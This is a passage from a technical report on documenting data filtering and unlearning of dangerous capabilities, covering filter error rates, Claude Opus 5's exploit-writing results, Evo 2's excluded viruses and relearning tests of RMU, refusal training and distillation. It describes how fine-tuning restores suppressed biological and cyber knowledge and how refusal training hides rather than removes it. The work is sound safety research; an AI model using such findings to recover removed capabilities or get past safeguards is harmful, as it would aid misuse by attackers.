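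The researchers ran the small model over the whole corpus because using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this would have cost too much. They also tried adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step, but with the combined filter, the trained model's score on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. The small model worked better alone, so they chose it for the final filter.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, which seems likely. Every test document was an answer to an exam question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was judging text that it or a closely related model had written, whereas web data includes forum threads, damaged tables and long papers with one relevant page. They also suspect that harm is difficult to define in a prompt and easier to learn from labelled examples. Another, simpler reason may be that the second step reviewed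 only documents the first had flagged. If so, it could return documents to the training set but could not catch any that the first had missed.

Whatever the cause, the F1 of 0.96 was measured on synthetic documents and was a poor guide to performance on the real corpus. A developer therefore has to record which data it used to measure a filter's error rates, including when it reuses an old filter on a new corpus. Chen and colleagues read samples of the real documents that their filter had flagged and found that these matched the information they wanted to remove. This is evidence of good precision, but it doesn't show what the filter missed. They also left resistance to fine-tuning for future work, so the study has no relearning test to consider alongside the filter record.

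### Filtering parts of documents

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard a farming document in full, even if only two of its sentences are about animal viruses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided this by classifying each token separately. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while preserving the closely related subject of biology.

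Sparse autoencoders were first used to label tokens in a sample of text. A small classifier was then trained on these labels so that it could process the whole corpus with little compute. Flagged tokens were either *masked*, so that the model still read them as context but did not learn to predict them, or *removed*, so that the model received a placeholder instead.

The classifier found some medical content in about 77 percent of the documents, but only 37 percent were more than a tenth medical. The other 40 percent contained only a little, and document filters handle such text badly. Rathi and Radford's own document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical.

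Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering using *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss on medical text. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computing used to train a model with token removal, and about 1/30 of that used with document filtering. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models, but they warn that much larger models might learn from the few examples that slip through.

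The 7,000 figure describes how little the model learned during pretraining, and an attacker would not need 7,000 times as much training to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford measured resistance to attack separately, by fine-tuning models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal signals on the target subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model. The model with masking needed 3 times as many, and the one with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

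That last figure is far from O'Brien and colleagues' result, in which document filtering beat methods applied after training by more than a factor of ten. The two experiments used different subjects, model sizes, comparison methods and standards of recovery, so neither ratio is a general rule. Medicine is also a very broad subject, so a document filter probably misses more passing mentions of it.

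Rathi and Radford's classifiers are another reason to be careful with F1. On their test documents, the document classifier scored 0.941 and the token classifier 0.894, but the token classifier made the better filter. The first score is calculated over documents and the second over tokens, so they aren't directly comparable.

In another experiment, they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. When the classifier was fairly accurate to begin with, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the filter removed more text made up for a poor classifier, given enough training, but the models also lost some ability in other subjects.

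Rathi and Radford also varied when filtering began. Waiting until 40 percent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so a filter record is incomplete without the point at which filtering started. They also expect that a developer could restore the removed subject relatively efficiently with further training, which is another reason for the record to cover midtraining.

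### How many documents get through

A filter with high recall can still leave many documents on the target subject in a pretraining corpus. Suppose a corpus has 500 million documents and 0.1 percent of them, or 500,000, are on the target subject. A filter with 95 percent recall would remove 475,000 of these and leave 25,000.

O'Brien and colleagues used about 25,000 documents in their fine-tuning attack, which the filtered models resisted. So 25,000 missed documents may not be enough to teach a model the subject. But a larger model might learn more from each one, and the missed documents may be unusually informative.

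Precision also falls when the target subject is rare. Suppose a classifier has 96 percent precision and recall on a test set in which half the documents are harmful. In the corpus above, it would catch 480,000 target documents but also flag about 20 million harmless ones, so its precision would be about 2 percent. An F1 score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how much good data a filter will discard.

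To check recall, a developer can read a random sample of the documents that the filter kept. If a share *p* of them is on the target subject, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting the probability of finding nothing to 5 percent gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3 ÷ *n*. If the developer reads 3,000 kept documents and finds nothing, the share could still be about 0.1 percent, or 500,000 documents, as many as there were before filtering. A filter that removed none of these documents would therefore pass this check about one time in 20.

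Lowering the limit to 25,000 documents, or 0.005 percent, requires a sample of about 60,000, which would take 1,000 hours to read at a minute per document. If 25,000 target documents do remain, the sample will contain three on average, so the developer will probably find some. An honest record would then give the number found and the range it implies for the total remaining. A language model could do the reading, but it also makes mistakes. If it recognises only 80 percent of target documents, the sample has to grow to about 75,000.

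It is more efficient to sample mainly from just below the threshold. Suppose that the 10 million kept documents with the highest scores contain 20,000 of the 25,000 missed ones. A sample of 3,000 from this band would contain about six target documents on average, compared with about 0.15 in a sample of 3,000 from the whole corpus. The developer can divide the kept documents into bands by score, sample each band, and add up the estimates:

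missed documents ≈ Σ N × (m ÷ n),

where *N* is the number of documents in a band, *n* is the number read and *m* is the number found. Six finds among 3,000 documents, in a band of 10 million, give an estimate of 20,000. The sample near the threshold also shows how many more target documents the filter would catch if the developer lowered the threshold a little, and how much harmless text that would cost.

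Sampling near the classifier's threshold will not find documents that the classifier wrongly gave very low scores. These may be in another language or use terms that were rare in the classifier's training data. Finding them takes a separate sample of low-scoring documents, and preferably a second search method that does not share the filter's weaknesses. Where a keyword list does all the filtering, as in O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining data, there are no scores to sort by, and the nearest equivalent to sampling near the threshold would be to sample documents with one keyword fewer than the filter required to remove them.

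### What a usable filter record contains

Even a perfect record of omission would leave open whether the model worked out the subject from related material. To show what the developer left out, the record needs at least the following:

- A definition of the target subject, with the instructions given to whoever labelled the documents and the decisions on borderline cases. If the details are hazardous, the developer can restrict them to auditors.
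- A list of every training stage that changed the weights, including midtraining and fine-tuning, with the datasets used in each. For each dataset, the record says whether the filter ran, from what point in training, and why not if it didn't. Synthetic data and replacement documents belong on this list.
- The filter as the developer actually ran it: code, keyword list, classifier version, thresholds, and whether it judged documents, passages or tokens.
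- The amount removed from each source at each stage, in both documents and tokens.
- Precision and recall, with a description of the data behind them: where the documents came from, who or what labelled them, what share was on the target subject, and whether the filter had already influenced which documents went into the test.
- The results of sampling the kept documents, with the number read and found in each score band, the reader's own error rate, and an upper estimate of how many target documents remain.
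- Known blind spots, such as languages, file formats or kinds of writing that the developer did not test.
- Raw scores for the filtered model and, if there is one, an unfiltered comparison model, with the level of chance, the margin of error, the question format and any relearning results.
- The dataset versions that went into each released set of weights.

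## Capabilities that appear although they were left out of training

A developer could keep a complete and accurate record of what it filtered out of the training data and still release a model that can do dangerous work. The model may have enough general skill to do the work without training on the subject, or it may have combined facts from harmless documents. It may also have learned from text written by another, unfiltered model. After release, someone may fine-tune it on the missing subject.

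For isolated facts, Deeb and Roger's information measure helps to show how much an omission can prove. As before, *Y* is the answer to a question and *θ* the model's weights. Let *D* be everything that shaped those weights. Training cannot create information about *Y*, so

I(θ, Y) ≤ I(D, Y).

If the training data contain no information about the answer, neither do the weights, and the model can only guess. A filter record usually supports only the weaker claim that no single document gives the answer. Suppose a filter removes every document that states the distance between two towns. One remaining document gives the train's travel time as two hours, and another gives its average speed as 90 kilometres an hour. A model that has learned both can work out that the distance is 180 kilometres.

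The inequality is less useful for skills such as finding faults in software, because such a skill can't be written down as a single answer and the data that teach it are spread across ordinary programming data.

### General skill: Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The *System Card* (2026) states that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any skill it shows in them probably comes from general improvement. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, says slightly more strongly that the company "intentionally avoided" such training, as it had for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

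Anthropic then tested the model with its safeguards switched off. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit, an attack that runs code of the attacker's choice. The Firefox 147 test starts from crashes in an old version of Firefox, without some of its usual defences. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model has to find a flaw in open-source software without hints and then exploit it. CyScenarioBench simulates attacks that take many steps across a network.

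| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any progress | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

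Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model with stronger cyber capabilities. The last column, calculated from Anthropic's figures, gives the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 as a share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

If Anthropic avoided cyber training for both Opus models, a change in that policy cannot explain the rise from 2 full exploits to 99. The most likely cause is better programming ability. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved most in coding, computer use and long office tasks. Writing an exploit requires many of the same abilities, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out why a program crashes and persisting after failed attempts.

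Newer data may also have helped. Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026, so its training data may include recent security writing, perhaps including discussion of the flaws in the public tests. CyScenarioBench guards against this because the company Irregular built its scenarios from scratch and keeps them private. The gain on CyScenarioBench was fairly small, but that test measures planning over a long operation more than exploit writing, so the small gain is weak evidence that newer data explains the larger gains elsewhere.

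General skill helped Opus 5 more with some parts of the work than with others. It almost matched Mythos 5 at getting started on OSS-Fuzz targets but produced less than a third as many full exploits. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the gap partly to the missing cyber training and partly, he suspects, to the model's smaller size. Separating the two causes would require a version of Opus 5 with cyber training or a version of Mythos 5 without it.

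The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 on three simulated networks. Anthropic reprints its findings in the system card:

- On "The Last Ones", a company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview.
- On "Doing Life", a similar network with basic security measures, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any previous model. It completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models.
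- On "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system, it captured three of five flags in its best attempts. Only Mythos Preview has completed this one, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute judged that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly secured company networks once inside them, about as well as the Mythos models can. It also noted that no defenders fought back and that the model received a starting point and an objective.

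This puts Opus 5 closer to Mythos 5 than most of Anthropic's own tests do, and Mowshowitz doubts that the two should be grouped together. The institute's results may differ from Anthropic's because the tasks differ. The institute's networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker may rely less on writing difficult new exploits, which is Opus 5's weakest area.

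### "Not trained on" is different from "filtered out"

None of these results shows that a filter failed. Anthropic lists web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as training data for Opus 5. It mentions deduplication and classification among its filtering methods but does not mention a filter for cybersecurity. The public web is full of bug reports, software patches and articles by security researchers, so Opus 5 was probably trained on a great deal of this material in pretraining.

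Opus 5 is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to write exploits without targeted training, but it is not evidence that a model could do so if its training data contained nothing about exploits.

Filtering can leave a detailed record, while a decision not to train on something may leave only a line in a planning document. What that line means depends on what the developer counts as a cyber task. A large collection of programming exercises will probably include some that involve a security fix. Anthropic could have left these in and still accurately said that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity. An auditor would need the company's definition of a cyber task and the results of any search for such tasks in the training data.

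### Facts pieced together from harmless data: Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model of DNA that predicts the next letter of a genome, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, documents a much more definite omission than Anthropic did. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes from all domains of life but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They also published the dataset, so outsiders can check what it contains.

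Brixi and colleagues tested whether leaving some genomes out of Evo 2's training data had worked. The model predicted those genomes poorly, and its outputs did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect human virus proteins. The developers write in Arc Institute's 2026 post *Evo 2* that their attempts to make the model generate proteins from disease-causing viruses gave "effectively random" results.

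In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, an outside group, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), examined the model's internal signals as well as its outputs. They used a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from those signals. Without changing the model's weights, they fitted the probe to 5,600 measured effects of mutations in human viruses and tested it on 148,505 others. The average rank correlation between its predictions and the measurements was 0.159, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This was comparable to the result for ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses.

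Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 had already encoded the knowledge during pretraining, but fitting the probe to virus data may account for much of the score. As a control, they fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1, an ordinary language model with no training on DNA sequences. Evo 2 scored 52.8 percent higher, which puts Llama's score at about 0.10.

Evo 2 could have learned something about the excluded viruses in two ways, even if its developers followed their exclusion rule perfectly. Mutations that damage a protein in bacteria or humans often do so for reasons that also apply in viruses, and Evo 2 had plenty of bacterial and human DNA to learn from. Animal genomes also contain remnants of ancient viral infections, which a rule excluding viral genomes does not by itself remove.

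A correlation of 0.159 is weak, and Wei and colleagues say that the model's current abilities are not readily exploitable. The result matters more for how developers check whether leaving out data removed a capability, because Brixi and colleagues found no correlation in the model's outputs, while a probe of its internal signals showed a weak one.

### Text from unfiltered models

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. If the model that writes the text (the teacher) contains knowledge of the omitted subject, its text can transfer some of that knowledge to the new model (the student), even if the student's web data contains nothing about the subject.

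If a teacher model generates a billion documents and one in 10,000 touches on the target subject, the training data will contain 100,000 relevant documents from the teacher. That is four times the number that the hypothetical filter with 95 percent recall missed. The developer can filter the teacher's output too, but a filter that works on web text may do badly on synthetic text, which would be the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found.

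Distillation makes training data harder to check. In its stricter form, the student model learns to match the probabilities the teacher model gives to every possible next token, as well as the token the teacher chooses. Those probabilities may carry information that nobody would notice by reading the text.

Anthropic used synthetic data to train Opus 5, but the system card's brief description of that data does not name the models that produced it. If one of them was good at cybersecurity, Opus 5 could have learned some of that skill from ordinary programming examples. Anthropic's test results cannot confirm or rule out this possibility. A direct test would train two otherwise identical student models, one on text from a filtered teacher model and the other on text from an unfiltered one, and compare them on the omitted subject.

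A developer who claims that a capability was left out of training should record, for each synthetic dataset, which model wrote it, what that model was prompted to write, and whether the output was filtered. The developer should record the same details for that model's training data, because it may have learned from another model.

### Fine-tuning after release

Brixi and colleagues published Evo 2's weights, so anyone can train it on the viruses they left out. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, measured how much capability such training restored. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of harmful human viruses and kept 12 others for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on bacteriophages.

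The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses evenly among them has a perplexity of 4.

| Median perplexity | Original Evo 2 | Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | Fine-tuned on human viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 110 genomes used for fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.73 | 2.16 |
| The 12 held-out genomes | 3.83 | 3.73 | 3.55 |

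The original model did little better than guessing, which supports the developers' account of what they left out of training. Fine-tuning greatly improved the model's predictions on the genomes used for it. The improvement on held-out genomes was small, and the difference from the control was not statistically significant. Black and colleagues leave this qualification out of their abstract. With only 12 test genomes, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

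Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict which mutations would help a virus absent from all the training data to escape antibodies. Each score is the chance that a model ranks a mutation that helps the virus escape above one that does not, so guessing would score 0.5. The model fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, while the original and the control did no better than guessing. EVEscape, a tool built for this task, scored 0.8. An attacker who wanted these predictions would do better with EVEscape, although Black and colleagues note that one fine-tuned model might serve many purposes that they did not test.

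Black and colleagues could run the model only on short stretches of DNA, which may have lowered its performance. They tested how well the model predicted, but not whether it could design new sequences.

Wei and colleagues found that recovery depended on how closely the fine-tuning data resembled the test data. When they fine-tuned Evo 2 on a group of related viruses but held back one species, its perplexity on that species fell to the level of ordinary, permitted DNA within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on a single high-end chip. When they held back a whole genus, a broader grouping, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20 percent in one virus family, while 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another.

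The average correlation between the model's outputs and the effects of mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, which took about 29 hours of computing on one chip. The probe's correlation had been close to that without any fine-tuning.

Both groups describe these gains as recovery or rescue, but Evo 2 may have been learning most of this material for the first time. If so, the capability really was "never learned", and it was easy to add because Evo 2 had already learned a lot about genomes and the missing sequences are in public databases. An accurate record that material was left out of training therefore offers little protection when a capable model can quickly learn the subject from public data.

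O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models resisted fine-tuning for much longer, through about 10,000 steps, which the researchers say appears to be more than earlier studies had tested. The figures are not directly comparable, because one experiment measured answers to biology questions and the other measured prediction of DNA. Part of the difference may be explained by the fact that closely related viral genomes share long stretches of sequence, while a biology exam covers many separate facts.

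GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites both Evo 2 studies and concludes that data filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it outright. It adds that fine-tuning a model in this way has historically taken time and skill. That is a reason to treat an omission as extra work for attackers, and to estimate the amount of work again as fine-tuning gets easier.

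### Which capabilities omission suits

Omission works best when a capability depends on a fact that nobody could work out, such as an unpublished measurement. If neither the training data nor anything derived from them carries information about the measurement, the inequality above guarantees that the model does not know it. O'Brien and colleagues' results support a similar but weaker claim about detailed biological knowledge, but their filtered models still did well when the prompt included the missing information.

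Leaving material out of training works badly when the hard part of an unwanted task resembles permitted work. To keep a model from learning the skills behind software exploits, a developer would have to remove much of what teaches it to program, and few customers would want the resulting model. Opus 5's cyber scores rose sharply even though Anthropic had left out targeted cyber training, which supports this view.

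Some evidence goes against a neat division between skills and facts. Opus 5 did not reach Mythos 5's level at writing exploits, so leaving out targeted training may have held back part of the skill. This result also gives little indication of what filtering out security text would have done. In contrast to the Opus 5 result, Rathi and Radford found that token filtering greatly weakened models in medicine, a broad field, while the models kept much of the related biology. However, their models were small, and predicting medical text is quite different from doing skilled medical work. For facts, the probe results for Evo 2 suggest that a model can learn a little about an excluded class from the rest of its training data.

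Many dangerous capabilities require both specific facts and general skills. A laboratory project, for example, needs facts that a filter can make scarce, but also the ability to find out why an experiment failed, which a model may learn from harmless science. A developer that leaves data out of training should therefore say which of the two it means to block and test the other separately.

For skills, the developer also has to repeat the tests with each new model. Anthropic says it applied the same policy on cyber training to Opus 4.8, which produced 2 full exploits, and to Opus 5, which produced 99. Mowshowitz expects that avoiding cyber training and keeping the model small "won't work for long". For Opus 5, Anthropic supplemented these measures with classifiers that block exploit writing and several other kinds of cyber work.

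## Documentation of the unlearning or suppression method

A developer that cannot keep a subject out of the training data can still try to remove or suppress the capability during or after training. The developer may say it "unlearned" the capability, but that word covers methods with very different effects. Some leave the weights unchanged, some alter a few layers, and some delete part of the network or train a new one. Any of them can produce a low score on a test of the capability, so an auditor needs to know which method the developer used and with what settings.

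Documentation should first show whether the method changed the model's weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, separates weight-based methods, which retrain the model, from inference-time methods, which may alter the prompt, filter the model's reasoning or edit its internal signals while it runs. Like output filters, inference-time methods hide the capability rather than remove it. One of them, Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, outperformed its rivals, but Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, did not count it as unlearning because it only filters the model's input.

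### Refusal training

Refusal training changes the model's weights, but it aims to change what the model says. In a common form called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer supplies two answers to each question and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely than the other. For a dangerous question, the preferred answer is a refusal. This objective doesn't require the model to lose the underlying knowledge, so the capability is probably hidden rather than removed.

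Łucki and colleagues compared DPO with two unlearning methods, RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO), on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. RMU scrambles the model's internal signals on the forget set, while NPO makes the dangerous answers less likely without supplying a preferred answer to replace them. For each WMDP question, the researchers counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a model could not score low just by refusing.

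| Model | WMDP biology score | Same score after light fine-tuning on other text | General knowledge (MMLU) before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | – | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

Refusal training produced the lowest score of the three methods, although it is the least likely to have removed anything. The fine-tuning text did not cover the removed subject and could hardly have taught it to the models, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. All three models recovered fully with more fine-tuning of the same kind.

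### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. *Gradient ascent* adjusts them in the opposite direction for the text in the forget set. Because this can damage the whole model, developers usually combine it with ordinary training on a retain set. The combination, called gradient difference, minimises

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain,

where each *L* on the right is the model's prediction loss on one of the two sets and α sets how strongly the developer protects the retain set. The first term has no natural stopping point. A model can always make the forget text a little less probable, so the number of steps and the value of α largely determine what comes out.

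The objective concerns only how probable the model makes certain text, and a model can change that without losing what it knows. Deeb and Roger tested how much knowledge remains after unlearning with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, working mainly with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They retrained the unlearned model on some of the removed facts and then tested it on the others. They chose facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so that retraining would not teach the model the facts being tested. They divided its accuracy by that of the original model after the same retraining, and called the result the recovery rate.

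For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5 percent. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retained subjects fell to 25 percent, accuracy on the removed years was still high after retraining.

They also tried their test on a model whose knowledge they had hidden on purpose. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98 percent of the questions correctly, and then unlearned the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 percent, and the test raised it back to 83 percent.

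Invented birthdays that the model learned through ordinary fine-tuning were easier to remove. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and wrong answers were below 35 percent. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2 percent accuracy in the same test, so these two methods may have erased nearly all knowledge of them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. A developer who validates an unlearning method on invented facts may therefore overestimate how well it removes knowledge from pretraining.

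### Scrambling internal signals

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on the model's activations instead of its outputs. Li and colleagues introduced it together with WMDP. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, RMU picks a random direction *u* and pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed point in that direction, while it holds the activations for retain-set text where they were. Let h(x) be the activations at a chosen layer for text *x* and h₀(x) the activations of the original model. The loss is then

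L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²,

where E is an average over the set, *c* sets the strength of the push and α the weight of the retain set.

The point *c·u* carries no information about the text, so the later layers receive something close to noise whenever the subject comes up. But the developer usually changes only a few layers. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), for example, RMU takes its loss at layer 7 and updates layers 5 to 7. The other layers keep whatever they store about the subject, so a hidden capability is likely.

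Knowing which method was used also helps an auditor choose a test. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers directly from the models' intermediate layers, accuracy was 31.8 percent for the RMU model, not far above guessing, and 48.2 percent for the refusal-trained model. An auditor who relied on this test would wrongly conclude that RMU had removed the knowledge. RMU had only disturbed the signals that the test uses, and fine-tuning and several other attacks brought the knowledge back.

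The documentation needs to include the method's settings as well as its name, because RMU is very sensitive to them. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) reports that most combinations of settings either had no effect on the model or seriously harmed its general ability. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) provides a usable record. For one dataset, it lists layer 7 as the target, changes to layers 5 to 7, a strength of 10, a forget weight of 2 and a retain weight of 16, plus the learning rate and batch size. For another, it lists a strength of 15 and weights of 0.25 and 1.

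Even those numbers can mislead a reader who applies them to a different model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) point out in *DETER* that activations vary in size between models, so the same *c* is a different intervention in each. They therefore set *c* as a multiple of the average activation size. Across their four models, the best retain weight fell from 125 in the smallest to 1 in the largest.

Circuit breaking is similar to RMU, but it turns activations away from the directions that represent the unwanted concepts instead of pushing them towards a random target. Glarou and Jaggi found that circuit breaking was less resistant to fine-tuning than RMU when both methods had reduced general performance by a similar amount.

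### Distillation into a fresh model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a clean experiment on why the method matters. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with Korean as the capability to remove. They trained a second model, the oracle, on English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages, and trained a third, randomly initialized model to do the same. Both copies behaved almost exactly like the oracle.

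When the researchers fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the others. The copy that had started from random weights learned at about the same speed as the oracle. The results were similar when the goal was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Two models can therefore give practically the same answers even though only one has a hidden capability, depending on the weights they started from.

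A developer would not normally have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues produced unlearned models with standard methods, including gradient difference and RMU, and trained fresh models on their outputs. The fresh models resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models, and in some cases about as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. A capability removed this way is closer to never learned than to hidden, because the new weights never held it.

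The result of distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one depends on how well the first model had unlearned. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the first model with 62 percent accuracy on the problems it was meant to keep and 6.8 percent on those it was meant to lose. For a method that makes the model's outputs as uncertain as possible, the corresponding figures were 80 and 1.3 percent. Distillation helped less after RMU, so the record should include the first model's scores.

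Training a fresh model is expensive. Lee and colleagues also offer a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − a) · θ_unlearned + a · b · N,

where *N* is random noise, *b* scales it and *a* runs from 0 to 1. At *a* = 0 the weights are those of the unlearned model, with whatever it still hides. At *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 they are completely random. The strongest setting matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the computing, on language and arithmetic tasks. "We used UNDO" could describe a model anywhere between the two ends, and a reader cannot place it without the value of *a*.

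### Storing the subject in parameters that can be deleted

Another approach is to control where the model stores a subject while it learns. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other hidden units for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. For some of the other articles, they switched off the reserved parameters so that the model would learn to work without them. They trained on the rest normally. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

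The researchers then fine-tuned several models until each predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data. The model with deleted parameters needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology text. A model trained on data that excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed the same amount. A model trained on data that excluded only the biology articles needed 85 million tokens, and a model treated with RMU needed 13 million. Deleting the parameters had therefore erased the capability, judged by how much training it took to restore.

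The method also tolerates labelling errors. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as capable in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount. What the model learned from the unlabelled text had mostly been stored in the reserved parameters, even without labels to direct it there. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

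However, the method slowed general learning by about 5 or 6 percent, and the models were too small to test on WMDP, so the evidence concerns only how well they predict text. One training run also produces two models, a complete one and one with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the documentation has to show auditors which one the developer tested and which it released.

### Suppression during pretraining

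Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with gradient ascent. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They ranked the documents in a web corpus by medical content and removed the highest-ranked, up to 20 percent of the corpus by length, from ordinary training. They used the most medical of these documents, which made up 5 percent of the corpus, for gradient ascent, taking one step on them after every 50 ordinary training steps. This added about 2 percent to the training compute.

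The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database and counted how many tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting such papers.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression | Suppression relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
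| 113 million | 0.13M | 0.16M | 0.17M | 0.39M | 3.05× |
| 224 million | 0.12M | 0.18M | 0.17M | 0.47M | 4.07× |
| 521 million | 0.12M | 0.18M | 0.16M | 1.58M | 13.53× |
| 1,030 million | 0.10M | 0.23M | 0.15M | 2.09M | 20.36× |

Suppression performed much better at every model size, and its lead grew with size. But the barrier was low in absolute terms, since every model caught up, and 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model. In a longer attack on the two largest models, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end when measured on medical questions, as opposed to medical text. Glarou and Jaggi say the trend may not hold for larger models or for dangerous subjects.

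Their most useful result for documentation is that the timing of gradient ascent affects how much text relearning takes. When they applied it to the finished 521-million-parameter model, relearning took 1.06 times as much text as after filtering alone, compared with 13.53 times when they applied it throughout pretraining with the same set of medical documents. A record that included the loss function and the forget set but not when gradient ascent was applied could describe either model.

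A much smaller detail made suppression look far more thorough without making the model any more resistant to fine-tuning. The optimiser (the software that updates the weights) keeps a running memory of past updates, and in the main experiments ordinary training and suppression each had their own. When they shared one in a 113-million-parameter model, the loss on medical text rose by 10.99 over the unfiltered model, compared with 0.47 with separate memories. But reversing the suppression took 1.62 times as much fine-tuning as reversing filtering, compared with 1.66 with separate memories, and nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps. Sharing the memory also seriously damaged the model's predictions of biology text.

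### More resistant than an ignorant model

The result of a relearning test can take the form of a ratio, with a filtered model as the baseline:

r = tokens the model needs to recover ÷ tokens a filtered model needs.

The ratio should be well below 1 if the capability is hidden, and about 1 if the model never learned it or the developer erased it. The table gives the ratios from three studies. A model trained on filtered data only approximates one trained with no data on the subject.

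| Study and model | Comparison model | r |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues: RMU | Strict document filter | 0.14 |
| Rathi and Radford: RMU | Document filter | 0.67 |
| Rathi and Radford: RMU | Token removal | 0.08 |
| Shilov and colleagues: deleted parameters | Strict document filter | 1.0 |
| Glarou and Jaggi: filtering, then RMU | Document filter | 1.47 |
| Glarou and Jaggi: filtering with suppression | Document filter | 20.36 |

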